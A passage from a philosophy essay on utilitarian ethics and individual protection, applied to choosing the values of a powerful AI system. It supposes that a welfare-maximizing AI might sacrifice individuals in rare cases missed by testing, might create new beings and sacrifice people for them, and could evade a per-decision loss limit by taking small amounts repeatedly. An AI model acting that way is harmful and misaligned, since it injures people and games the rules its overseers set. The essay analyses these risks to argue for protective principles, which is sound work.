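Chappell and Hare show that a utilitarian can care about people as individuals, which is a good answer to anyone who says utilitarians must see people as interchangeable containers of happiness. But Ruth's complaint is that Amy would still take 10 units from her to give the others 15, even though Amy would be sorry about it. Chappell recognizes that many philosophers use "separateness" to mean that trading one person's loss for another's gain is harder to justify than a trade within one life. He thinks that claim is false, and not obvious enough to use as an objection. He may be right, but that doesn't depend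 on whether the world becomes rich.

Jim is also easier to argue against than Leo. Leo can want everyone to flourish, and care more when five people suffer than when one does, while still believing that other people's gains don't entitle him to take what he owes his translator.

Chappell and Meissner also point out that rival theories impose losses on some people for the sake of others. They quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who say that anyone in favor of taxing high earners to help people in need accepts such losses. The philosopher David Brink observes that Rawls's own theory often requires sacrifices from the wealthy without compensating them. Most critics therefore can't object to every uncompensated loss and have to say which ones are wrong, as Rawls does when he gives priority to liberty and to the worst off.

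### Choosing the values of a powerful AI system

Tasioulas (2022) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that an approach that aims to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible has become influential in AI ethics. He attributes its influence to a habit of optimizing among computer scientists, economists and other powerful people. A system with a goal of this kind, such as producing the greatest sum of welfare, will keep pursuing it even if AI does not make everyone rich. This matters because a developer might consider the goal safe only because they expect that wealth.

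Ordinary testing might not reveal the danger. Suppose developers test one AI system that reasons like Nina and another that reasons like Leo on 10,000 cases. In each case, treating everyone well also produces the most welfare, so both systems pass every time. After release, sacrificing someone produces more welfare in one case in 10,000. A human official might never face such a case in her career, but if the system that reasons like Nina makes a million decisions a day, it will sacrifice someone about 100 times a day.

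Hare imagined an "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. It would need only critical thinking, not ingrained principles. Hare writes that people who come closer to this state can more often take the risk of breaking their principles in unusual cases. Similarly, the more an AI system resembled the archangel, the less reason it would have to follow the simple rules that protect people from human utilitarians.

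He also warns that we have to know how far we can trust ourselves to think like archangels, or we may end up as fallen ones. His archangel gives its human children firm principles instead of teaching them to calculate in every case, because it knows they would get the answers wrong. Utilitarian developers who can't be sure of a system's knowledge or motives have the same reason to give it firm principles against harming people. These principles could protect Ruth very well, but the system would no longer be a strict maximizer, and her safety would not depend on a forecast about wealth.

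A powerful AI system might also change the facts that its designers were counting on. Rawls set aside the ethics of creation because it seemed beyond human understanding. But a system that can design new minds has some of the choices Rawls left to a god. If it aims to maximize total welfare, it may create new beings and then sacrifice Ruth for their sake.

### Rules that forbid too much

A rule against all sacrifice would also be a poor guide for an AI system. Suppose a new drug would save a million lives, but noise from the factory would keep Ruth awake for one night and she refuses any payment for it. The rule would forbid making the drug. A system that followed it strictly might be unable to do much, since almost any large project leaves somebody slightly worse off.

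Refusing to add up small gains can make everyone worse off, as a case from Parfit shows. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of other people an extra minute each. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, we face this choice once for each member. Everyone gains a year if we always choose the year, but about two years if we always choose the minutes. Chappell and Meissner add that a rule of always helping the worst-off person first would favor giving that person a lollipop over preventing a nuclear war that would leave him unharmed.

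A rule that allows losses but requires full compensation is more sensible, and abundance makes it much cheaper to follow. A government in a poor world might have to choose between compensating the people a project harms and saving other people's lives, while a government in a rich world could afford both. So the prospect of great wealth is a good reason to give an AI system a principle that protects people.

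Money can't repair every loss, though, and the rule still has to cover Ruth's night of sleep. The rule could allow an irreparable loss when others gain at least 100 times as much. The drug would easily pass that test, but so would taking everything from Ruth to benefit a digital mind that gets a million times as much welfare from the same resources.

Setting an absolute limit on serious losses, and weighing only the small ones, would stop that. But someone would have to decide where serious losses begin, and an AI system could stay below the limit by taking a little at a time. If no single decision may take more than 5 units from Ruth, ten decisions that each take 2 would leave her 20 units worse off without breaking the rule. The limit could apply to her total losses over the years, but someone would then have to choose a baseline for measuring them.
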